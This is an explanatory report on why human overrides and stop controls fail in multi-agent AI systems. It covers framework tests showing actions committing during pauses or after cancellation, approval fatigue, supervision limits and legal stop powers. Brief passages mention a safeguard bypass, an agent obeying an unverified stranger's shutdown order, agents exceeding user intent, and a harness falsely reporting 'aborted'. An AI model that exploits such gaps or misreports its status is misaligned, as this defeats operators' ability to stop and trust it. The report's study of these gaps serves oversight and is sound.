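# How human override and control fail in multi-agent AI systems

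## What is a human override in a multi-agent system, and when has it worked?

A human override is an intervention by a person that is meant to change what an AI system is doing. The person may pause the system, refuse an action it proposes, cancel a job, withdraw a permission or shut everything down. When one program runs on one machine, the order acts on it directly. In a multi-agent system, where several AI agents share work, permissions and tools, the order has to reach every agent concerned and any work those agents have already passed to other programs. Whether the override worked depends on what happens afterwards in payment systems, mailboxes and databases, which an agent's on-screen status ("stopped", "cancelled") may not reflect.

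An agent here means a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe its work as a repeated loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. They call a system multi-agent when it has more than one agent and the agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Few organisations deliberately build such systems yet. The industry representatives they consulted mostly ran separate agents, and the main exception was coding tools, where one agent starts several worker agents and splits a task among them. There are reasons to expect more multi-agent systems. For example, when a new employee joins, a personnel agent would need to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and payroll (Reid, O'Callaghan and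 colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*).

### A small example

A hypothetical company owes its customers refunds after an outage. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents (sub-agents), divides the job between two of them. A billing agent calculates and pays each refund, and an e-mail agent writes to each customer.

The billing agent's model cannot move money by itself. It produces text, such as a request to pay a customer 20 dollars, and conventional software carries out the request. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) concludes that because this software is conventional, conventional measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. In the example company, the software includes a tool gateway, which checks an agent's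 permission before passing its request to a tool.

An effect is a change that an agent makes outside itself, such as issuing a refund or sending an e-mail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places each effect's commit point at the moment when the tool can no longer take the effect back on its own, for instance when a mail system has accepted a message for delivery or a request has captured a payment. An override can still stop a refund request that is waiting at the gateway, because the refund has not committed.

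The payment account and the mail account are separate environments, each with its own permissions and records. When the finance manager looks at the payment log, she sees the refunds but not the e-mails. To stop the whole job, she has to act on both accounts or on something that controls both.

### The kinds of override

Suppose the manager discovers that the refunds are ten times too large. The table lists her options and what she could reasonably expect to happen after each.

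| Override | In the refund run | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | The run waits for her answer before it pays | No effect that the pause covers commits before she answers |
| Rejection | She answers no | The payment she refused never goes through |
| Cancellation | She ends the run | No further effect of the run commits once she sees that it has ended |
| Timeout | A time limit that she set earlier ends the run | No further effect commits once the system reports the timeout |
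| Revocation | She withdraws the billing agent's permission to pay | No further payment goes through under that permission |
| Shutdown | She ends all three agents and everything they started | No agent, timer or program from the run continues to act |

The expectations for pauses, rejections, cancellations and timeouts follow Khan, who adds that when a run resumes after a pause, each effect should happen at most once, so that an approval does not pay a customer twice. Khan derives these rules from the names of the controls, vendors' documentation and the advice practitioners give one another. No vendor has promised them as a formal specification, and none of the six frameworks Khan tested met them all.

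According to their own documentation, some controls do less than their names suggest. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the controls of seven frameworks and protocols for building agent systems. In A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, an operator can cancel one task at a time, but according to its documentation "success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and on the number of steps. There are good reasons for some of these limitations. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a remote service can often discard a task it has not yet accepted, but a task near completion may reach its commit point before the cancellation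 takes effect. A protocol therefore cannot guarantee that cancellation will succeed in both cases.

Revocations differ in how long they last and how much they remove. Zhan and colleagues distinguish a reversible hold, which an operator can lift after understanding the problem, from a permanent revocation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its entitlements. After a revocation alone, the billing agent might still appear in the payment provider's list of trusted clients.

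Shutdown is the broadest order and the hardest to define. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez objects that the phrase doesn't specify what counts as a safe state. In the refund run, a halt after the payment but before the ledger entry would leave a refund missing from the company's accounts. In a multi-agent system, a shutdown also has to reach the sub-agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator signal its sub-agents to shut down whenever it is shut down, and that each agent have a limited lifespan in case the signal fails.

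### Four different results

An operator who says "stop it" may want to end a process, revoke a permission, prevent an effect or undo one. These often happen together, but each can happen without the others.

Ending a process stops only one running program. Zhu and Wang note that queued messages, scheduled jobs, credentials the agent passed on, and reservations held by an outside provider can all remain. If the billing agent has already placed forty refunds in the provider's queue, the provider may pay them after the agent has stopped. Stopping a process can also trigger a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. An operator would need to disable that task before stopping the agent.

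Removing a permission blocks one way of acting, but it may not cover credentials that the agent derived from the original one, or work that a service accepted while the permission was valid. Zhu and Wang construct a case in which a controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the original credential and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker still completes the operation from a message already in its queue. The controller would be wrong to conclude from these three accurate observations that the work has stopped.

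Preventing an effect means that it never passes its commit point, whatever the agents are doing. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home service. A planner wrote a schedule with a corrupted entry, an assistant read it and began to send wrong commands to a lamp, and an unrelated automation agent controlled two other devices. The researchers triggered an alert 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, in place of a person noticing the fault, and then compared responses over five runs each:

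- With no response, an average of 13 wrong lamp commands committed after the alert.
- Blocking the faulty schedule at its source changed nothing, since the assistant had already read it: 13 commands again.
- Blocking every device command brought the number to zero, but it also silenced the healthy automation agent.
- Pausing the affected assistant runs brought it to zero and left the automation agent working.
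- Withdrawing only the assistant's permission to command the lamp had the same result for the lamp and the automation agent, and the assistant went on answering users.

The last response prevented the effect without ending the process, but it did not repair the assistant, which already had the bad schedule in its memory. None of the assistant's answers to users were correct under any of the responses to this late alert.

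Undoing an effect is a separate task, and sometimes an impossible one. The company can ask for its money back, but it cannot undo the sending of an e-mail that a customer has already read. Several frameworks offer "rollback", but the word usually refers to the program's saved state. LangGraph, for example, can return a run to an earlier point and execute every later step again, but this does not recall messages already sent. Public documents rarely specify which effects an operator could reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public artifacts about agentic systems, found recovery or rollback clearly present in 2 and partly present in 38. These counts reflect only what can be reconstructed from the documents, and the systems may have unpublished controls.

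For the rest, "override" refers to the attempt to prevent further effects, and repair is a task that comes afterwards.

### The stages of an override

An override passes through five stages. In the refund run they might look like this:

1. **Someone notices.** A customer telephones about a refund of 200 dollars, and the manager checks the log.
2. **Someone decides and issues the order.** The manager withdraws the refund run's permissions to pay and to write to customers.
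3. **The order spreads.** The company's systems send it to the gateways and agents that need it.
4. **Each gateway or agent enforces it.** The payment gateway begins to refuse refund requests, and the mail gateway begins to refuse refund notices.
5. **Effects cease.** The last refund or notice that could still commit has either committed or failed.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the withdrawal of a permission more finely, into stages C0 to C5. The issuer records the withdrawal (C0) and queues a signed message (C1). The receiving server acknowledges the message (C2) and stores it (C3). Every gateway concerned begins to refuse the permission and returns a receipt (C4), and no effect that the permission covered commits during a set observation period (C5). In the scheme above, C0 is the order, C1–C3 are its spread, C4 is enforcement and C5 is the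 end of effects. Liu and colleagues treat a withdrawal as complete only when C0, C4 at every gateway and C5 all hold. A stored message (C3) is only evidence of progress, because the server can still fail to pass it on.

In terms of these stages, an override most often falls short by being late or partial, and it can be both. An override is late when it is enforced only after effects it was meant to prevent have committed. If the manager issues her order at 10:00 and the payment gateway starts refusing refunds at 10:02, any refunds paid in those two minutes make the override late, even though it works perfectly from then on. An override is partial when it reaches some agents, permissions or pending tasks but misses others. If the payment gateway enforces the order but the mail gateway never receives it, customers continue to get notices of refunds that nobody will pay.

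A partial override needs a defined target. Suppose the e-mail agent also answers support questions, under a separate permission from the support team. The manager's order should end the refund notices but not the support replies. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revocation in workflows that span several organisations, therefore requires a revocation to name the exact grant of permission it removes. An order with the wrong target can miss agents that should lose their authority (under-revocation) or cut off agents that still hold it through another valid route (over-revocation).

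An override has fully worked when every path to the effects it targeted is closed and none of those effects committed after the decision. Few large systems will meet that standard exactly, because orders take time to arrive, so it is more useful to count how many of the targeted effects committed after the decision.

### Counting effects after the decision

A simple measure multiplies two quantities for each agent and adds up the results:

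**E = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ**

E is the number of effects that commit after the decision. For each of the n agents, r is the rate at which it produces effects, and d is the time from the decision until its last path to effects closes. That path might be a queue or a timer, so d can extend well past the point when the agent itself stops. E excludes effects that commit before the decision. Those depend on how quickly people notice and decide.

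An invented example illustrates the measure. A company has 100 agents that each commit 2 effects a minute. A manager orders a stop, which halts 95 agents after 10 seconds but misses the other 5, which continue until their permission expires after 60 minutes.

- The 95 agents commit 95 × 2 × (10/60), or about 32 effects.
- The 5 agents commit 5 × 2 × 60 = 600 effects.

The total is about 632 effects, and the five agents that the order missed account for 95% of them. Halving the delay for the other 95 agents would avoid 16 effects. Reaching one of the missed five within 10 seconds would avoid about 120. If an order took a full minute but reached all 100 agents, 200 effects would still occur, less than a third of the total for the faster order.

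In this example, missing a few agents leads to more effects than reaching the rest slowly, but that depends on the permission lasting 60 minutes. If it expired after one minute, the five missed agents would commit only 10 effects, and the 10-second delay in reaching the others would account for more.

The calculation assumes that every agent works at a constant rate and that every effect does equal harm, and neither is true in general. In the smart-home service, the first preventable lamp command came a median of 7.6 seconds after the alert, while Zhan and colleagues report that 99% of control commands to their busiest site took no more than about 2.3 seconds. A delay of that length would typically have let no preventable commands through in the smart-home service, although a constant rate would have predicted some. When rates vary, multiplying rate by delay has to be replaced by counting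 the effects that commit during the delay.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measured how many more commands a single agent issued after it was ordered to halt. The agent was running a routine check of a server, and the order came after its first or second command. The check only read information, so the count measures continued activity, not harm.

Treating all effects as equally harmful is the more serious simplification. One mistaken payment of 50,000 dollars matters more than 600 duplicate notices. A company that knew the likely cost of one effect from each agent could multiply that agent's term by it. It might then try to reach the agent with authority over large payments first, even if that agent acted only twice a day.

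## Can people notice, decide and act in time, and who is allowed to?

Before a stop order can spread through a system, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene and have the authority to do so. How much time they have depends on the kind of override. If a run pauses for approval and the pause works, a slow answer delays the job but lets no effect through. If the run continues while someone watches it, more effects can commit while that person hesitates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that people took a median of 16 seconds to answer even a simple approval prompt. The smart-home experiment involved a different task, but someone working at that speed would typically have been too late to prevent its first wrong lamp command.

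### Noticing

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Perez adds that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, as supervisors of agents usually do. Approval prompts avoid long stretches of passive monitoring by bringing each action to the person, but they cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. After clicking "approve" many times, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

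The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. In a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through each coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

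The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures when it replaced prompts with an automated check as the default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison.

Smaller studies suggest the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval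 may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A tool that stops asking about actions the user has always approved could therefore be learning from clicks made without judgement.

People still interrupt agents. Blockchain News reports that, in Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models, new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users step in when something seems unusual, though The Decoder considers the increase small. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and interrupting. The figures do not measure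 how many interruptions came early enough to prevent anything.

### Understanding

A careful reader can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found such uninformative prompts in 31 of its 290 reports.

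The information a person needs to notice a problem can also be several steps back. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the violation. In a multi-agent system, one agent might build the file and another might send it, and a person following only the second agent would have even less chance of noticing.

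To test whether better prompts help, the researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays, so each display was tested with 120 unsafe and 120 safe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
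| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the same information better is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence display lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis. In the cases that most resemble a chain of agents, where a violation depended on a link across several steps, the log and the consequence display did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

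### Is human approval worth keeping?

The volunteers who saw only a short description still refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies used different requests and different people, but the setting may explain part of the gap. The volunteers only had to review 12 requests, while the testers were trying to finish coding work and saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. People may judge requests reasonably well when they have few to review and no other work to do.

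Claude Code's usage figures fit that explanation. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans for reasons of taste or efficiency rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans.

Having people write permission rules in advance, instead of asking them about each action, has weaknesses too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared the two approaches. Participants who answered a prompt for each action approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). In the initial sample of 94 people, the group that wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered prompts (95% interval 10 to 40 points).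 Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A person may also know something that no permission check takes into account. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed what the user intended. In the refund run, the billing agent has permission to pay 200 dollars, and only someone who knows why the company is paying refunds would recognise that the right amount was 20.

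Relying on human approval can provide reassurance without control. Perez cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that these policies legitimize automated systems by relying on a check that people cannot perform. The person who approves the system's actions can then become what Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control.

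On this evidence, approval is a weak defence when reviewers face hundreds of routine actions. It is more reasonable for a few large or irreversible actions, such as a payment of 50,000 dollars, provided the reviewer sees what led to the request. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an effect is recoverable and require extra confirmation when it is not.

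### Deciding to stop

Even a trained person who has the information and a clear duty to stop may carry on. Airline policy generally requires pilots to abandon a landing and climb away, called a go-around, if the aircraft is off its proper speed or path late in its approach to the runway. Perez uses this as an example of people not using a stop that was available and required, because only about 3% of these unstable approaches end in a go-around.

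Perez takes the figure from *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation. According to its background chapter, 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of those, so they go around in 3% to 5%. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) attributes the 97% to a review of the year that James Burin presented at a safety conference in November 2011. Blajev and Curtis also cite Burin, along with work by Klinect and Pursey. The 3% estimate therefore dates from 2011 or earlier and may not describe current flying.

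The foundation's project surveyed 2,340 pilots about why they continued an approach or went around. Smith and colleagues report that those who continued had perceived far less risk. These pilots also said their companies' response was neither clearly critical nor clearly supportive, which could make ignoring the rule seem normal. These are pilots' own recollections, and some of the decisions to continue may have been sensible. Blajev and Curtis note that pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, and that crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one of every ten go-arounds.

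The same reluctance could affect the manager in the refund run. The manager can see that stopping the run will make customers with valid claims wait longer, while the harm from continuing may still look uncertain. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts, compliance targets and a follow-up without punishment whenever a crew continues an unstable approach to landing. A company could likewise review cases where staff saw an agent's warning and let the agent continue.

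Such habits may be changeable. Perez describes a man who was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

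### How many agents can one person supervise?

Supervising several agents divides the operator's attention. Researchers in human–robot interaction use a simple estimate, the fan-out, for the number of robots that one operator can handle:

**Fan-out ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to check an agent and put it back on course. If an agent can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can handle 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 agents, a number called the fan-out. The "+ 1" is the agent receiving attention. The operator spends a minute with each of the ten and returns to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

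Ten is an upper limit, since ten one-minute visits fill the ten-minute cycle and leave no time for anything unexpected. The estimate also assumes that agents need attention one at a time. If all ten instead read the same corrupted schedule and raise alarms together, the operator stops the first after one minute, the second after two and the last after ten. If each agent commits two effects a minute until it stops, the total is 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110 effects. A single order that stopped all ten after one minute would allow 20.

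Linked failures also change the formula's inputs. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault takes longer than a routine check. If interaction time rises from 1 minute to 4, the fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.25, or three agents. An agent that the operator has just corrected may then receive the same bad data from a neighbour and need attention again after 3 minutes. The fan-out then falls to 3 ÷ 4 + 1 = 1.75, so the operator can manage only one agent, even though the number of agents in the system hasn't changed. Reid and colleagues include this kind of overload, in which oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene, among the failure modes of multi-agent systems.

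A team should therefore staff for the worst plausible linked failure, not the routine fan-out. It also needs a way to stop a group of agents with one command, because a person handling alarms one at a time will fall behind.

### Who can stop what?

A person who notices a fault may not have permission to stop it. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers according to how much common governance binds the agents. Applied to stopping, the tiers look like this:

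| Tier | Example | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A company runs its own agents for processing claims | The company can order every agent to stop |
| Federated governance | Several companies place agents in a marketplace with agreed rules | Each company can stop its own agents, and the agreed rules determine whether anyone can stop the others |
| Open environments | Agents deal with unknown agents over the public internet | Each organisation can stop its own agents and refuse to deal with others, but no central authority can stop them all |

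Suppose the refund company's billing agent passes some payments to an agent run by a partner company. The manager can stop her own agents, but she can't shut down the partner's agent herself. The partner's staff might be asleep, or might disagree that anything is wrong. If the two companies haven't agreed in advance who may order a stop and how quickly the other must respond, they will have to negotiate while the payments continue.

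Even in the first tier, a company rarely controls everything its agents run on. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. The company using the agent typically controls the connections to tools. The model's provider controls the model and usually the servers that run it, while cloud operators, chip makers, regulators and electricity suppliers influence the rest. Halting an agent at any of these places doesn't recall work it has already passed on, and cutting the power can also destroy the logs investigators would need.

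In the refund run, the employee who answers the customer's call learns of the fault first but has no authority to withdraw the agents' permissions. Oil refineries have the same problem. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could similarly let its support staff recommend stopping a run, or even let them pause it while the manager decides.

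The more people are allowed to override an agent, the more important it is to check who is giving the orders. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when a stranger told it to, because it had not checked that the stranger was its owner.

### What does the law provide?

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that their overseers can use. The provider must build it, and the organisation using the system must assign the overseers. Article 26(5) also requires that organisation to suspend the system when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. But Perez finds no rule on who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what happens if the halt fails or comes too late. Public authorities can restrict a system or recall it from the market,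 but the Act does not give them the power to use the stop button.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks for governing AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables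 the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The survey leaves out general laws that can also be used to stop an AI system, such as vehicle codes.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would create the first public power aimed at AI systems in operation. Developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined type of incident. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, and the House referred it to a subcommittee. It had not become law by early October, when Perez surveyed the field. The bill does not set the order in which developers should apply the measures or cover the servers,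 processors or power supply.

An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### A stop that could not be narrowed

General legal powers can still halt an AI system, sometimes more broadly than anyone intended. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with safeguards that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The government cited a demonstrated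 way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

Perez recounts that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover. The company could cut off access, and the government asserted the authority to order it, but neither could limit the cutoff to the people the directive named. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive.

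A company whose agents all share one credential would face a similar choice on a smaller scale. If one agent malfunctioned, the company could withdraw the credential and stop the healthy agents too, or leave the faulty agent running while it looked for a way to stop only that agent.

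## Why can an action go through after a person has paused, rejected or cancelled it?

Even if the manager in the refund run notices the fault in time, has the authority to intervene and presses the right button, a refund can still go through. The software that runs the agents does several things at once, and the button may stop only some of them. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Khan tested six frameworks against four conditions: a pause holds back every effect it covers, a rejected action never happens, resuming a run does not repeat an action, and no action takes effect after the system has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

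### How Khan tested the controls

Khan wrote small test programs for each framework, with a fixed script in place of the language model, so a violation could only come from the way the framework ran the work. Each program set up one situation, such as an approval request with another action running alongside it, and logged every effect and what the person at the controls would have seen. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

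Five of the frameworks use Python: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth, LangGraph.js, is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The results describe particular releases. Khan compared two releases only for LangGraph, which behaved the same in both.

Khan, the study's only author, also designed the repair it recommends, an external gate that every effect must pass. He released the paper before it had passed peer review. He has made the test programs available to reviewers, and because the programs need no model, other researchers could repeat the framework tests cheaply.

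### A parallel action goes through during the pause

Suppose the company requires approval for refunds above 1,000 dollars, and a fault has made every refund ten times too large:

1. The billing agent requests two refunds at once, 2,000 dollars for a business and 200 dollars for a household.
2. The framework starts each refund on its own branch, a line of work that runs alongside others. The larger refund needs approval, so its branch stops and the manager receives a request.
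3. The other branch continues, and the payment provider pays the household 200 dollars.
4. The manager reads the request, realises that the amounts are wrong and rejects it.

Her rejection stops the $2,000 refund, but the household has already received $180 too much. The pause was a partial override because it reached only one of the two branches.

The manager could not have prevented this by answering faster. LangGraph runs a workflow in steps and starts everything scheduled for a step together. It waits until the step is over before returning control to the program that shows her the request, and by then the parallel action has committed. Khan tried pauses of five lengths, from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action went through in all 20 runs at each length.

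The parallel action went through in all five implementations that can pause for approval before an action. These five cover four independent designs, because LangGraph and LangGraph.js share one. CrewAI takes a person's comments only after a tool has run, so it has no pause before the action to test.

Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to check that the result did not depend on how he had written his test program. Each had three to eight parts, including one approval request and one to three actions with effects.

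| Position of the action | Went through during the pause |
|---|---|
| On a parallel branch, in the same step as the request | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the request, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The pause therefore blocked everything that had not yet started, but every action in the step already under way still went through.

A framework's developers could reply that this is correct behaviour. Each random workflow contained a single approval request, so the actions that went through did not require approval. The company in the example could have required approval for small refunds too. Khan agrees that parallel branches should not generally block one another. But he argues that someone who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" expects no refund until she agrees. In the random workflows, LangGraph held back every action that came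 after the request on the same branch until the request was approved. The expectation fails if the request and the refund are on different branches, or if the manager thinks "paused" means that the whole run has stopped.

Users have some reason to think that an interruption stops everything in a run. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a discussion on the forum of LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, one participant tells another that a run cannot be partially interrupted.

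Khan argues that a framework has three choices when an approval request and another consequential action fall in the same step. It can make the other action wait, which loses some of the speed of parallel work. It can let the other action through. Or it can check each action at the point where it would take effect, using a component that the step's schedule does not control. Khan assumes that parallel branches can carry out their actions independently and that an approval request pauses only its own branch. None of the frameworks he tested makes the other action wait.

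### A resumed step repeats an earlier action

An approval can also cause a duplicate. Suppose one step of the refund run pays a customer the correct 20 dollars and then asks the manager whether to add a 10-dollar goodwill credit:

1. The billing agent pays the 20 dollars.
2. The step asks for approval of the credit. The framework saves the state of the run and pauses.
3. An hour later, the manager approves.
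4. The framework starts the step again from its beginning, and the billing agent pays another 20 dollars.
5. The step reaches the approval request, finds her answer and adds the credit.

The customer receives 50 dollars instead of 30, although the manager made the right decision and the framework carried it out.

Both versions of LangGraph repeated the action in Khan's tests. They resume from the start of the interrupted step, so anything the step did before asking for approval happens again. LangChain documents this behavior, but developers still run into it. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on the company's forum, a developer describes duplicate log entries at every resume. The team would have to split each affected step in two, which the developer calls "ceremony forced by the runtime", to make the earlier work run only once.

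Splitting the step works. In the random workflows, the part that contained the approval request ran again after every resume, but the completed actions were in separate parts and each happened exactly once. In the example, the payment would go in one step and the question about the credit in the next.

LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK did not repeat the action, because they record completed work and reuse the saved results when a run resumes. A tool can also limit the harm. For example, a payment provider that checks for duplicates can refuse the second request if the company sends the same reference number with both.

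A crash is harder to handle when nobody can tell whether an action finished. Repeating the action could pay the customer twice, and skipping it could leave the customer unpaid. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes Crewroom, an agent program Joshi built that records a consequential action before starting it. If Crewroom then crashes before it has a result, it tells the model that the outcome is unknown and to check before repeating the action. In the refund run, the billing agent would look for the payment in the provider's records before trying again.

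### A worker finishes after the cancellation

Payment providers can be slow, so the company's software might hand each refund to a worker, a part of the program that runs separately so that the rest doesn't have to wait. Suppose a worker starts preparing a $200 refund, and two seconds later the manager cancels the run. Her screen shows that the run has ended, but the cancellation stopped the part of the program that coordinates the agents and never reached the worker. Three seconds after the cancellation, the worker sends its request and the provider pays the refund. Khan calls this a cancellation orphan.

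Whether a cancelled action still goes through depends on how the program runs it, which the manager cannot see. Python programs commonly run such work as an asynchronous task or on a thread. The program can cancel an asynchronous task whenever the task is waiting for something. A thread runs independently, so cancelling the task that is waiting for its result doesn't stop the thread. In all five Python frameworks, an action on a worker thread committed after the cancellation. Khan also tested asynchronous tasks in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK, and all three cancelled them cleanly.

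In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous work continued and took effect after the system had acknowledged the cancellation. JavaScript represents unfinished work as a "promise", which a program cannot interrupt from outside.

Joshi found a similar failure in Crewroom. When he pressed the stop key during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three trials. By contrast, when the part of Crewroom that runs the agent crashed, the command ended with it in all three trials.

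In Joshi's other tests, Crewroom started no new tools and made no new model requests after a stop, so the failure concerned work already in progress. The false report could cause further harm, because a billing agent told that a refund was "aborted" might reasonably pay it again. Joshi ran these trials only on Crewroom, though he tested ten other agent programs by hand, and he assessed the results himself. The trials show that the failure occurs outside Khan's six frameworks, but not how common it is.

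He also describes two ways a stopped action can start again. An approval request may stay on the screen after the stop, and someone who then clicks "Allow" starts the action. Crewroom avoids this by withdrawing all open requests when a person stops a run. A program may also keep a record that marks the run as interrupted by a crash, so when it restarts, it can continue work that a person deliberately ended.

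Some frameworks let the operator choose what happens to work in progress. According to CloudWeGo's documentation, *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the Eino framework can cancel an agent immediately, after the model's current reply, or after all running tool calls have finished. Eino then reports whether the cancellation took effect or the agent finished first. If the manager waits for the tools, the 200-dollar refund still goes through, but she has no reason to believe that she prevented it. Khan did not test whether Eino behaves as documented.

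### An action lands after a reported timeout

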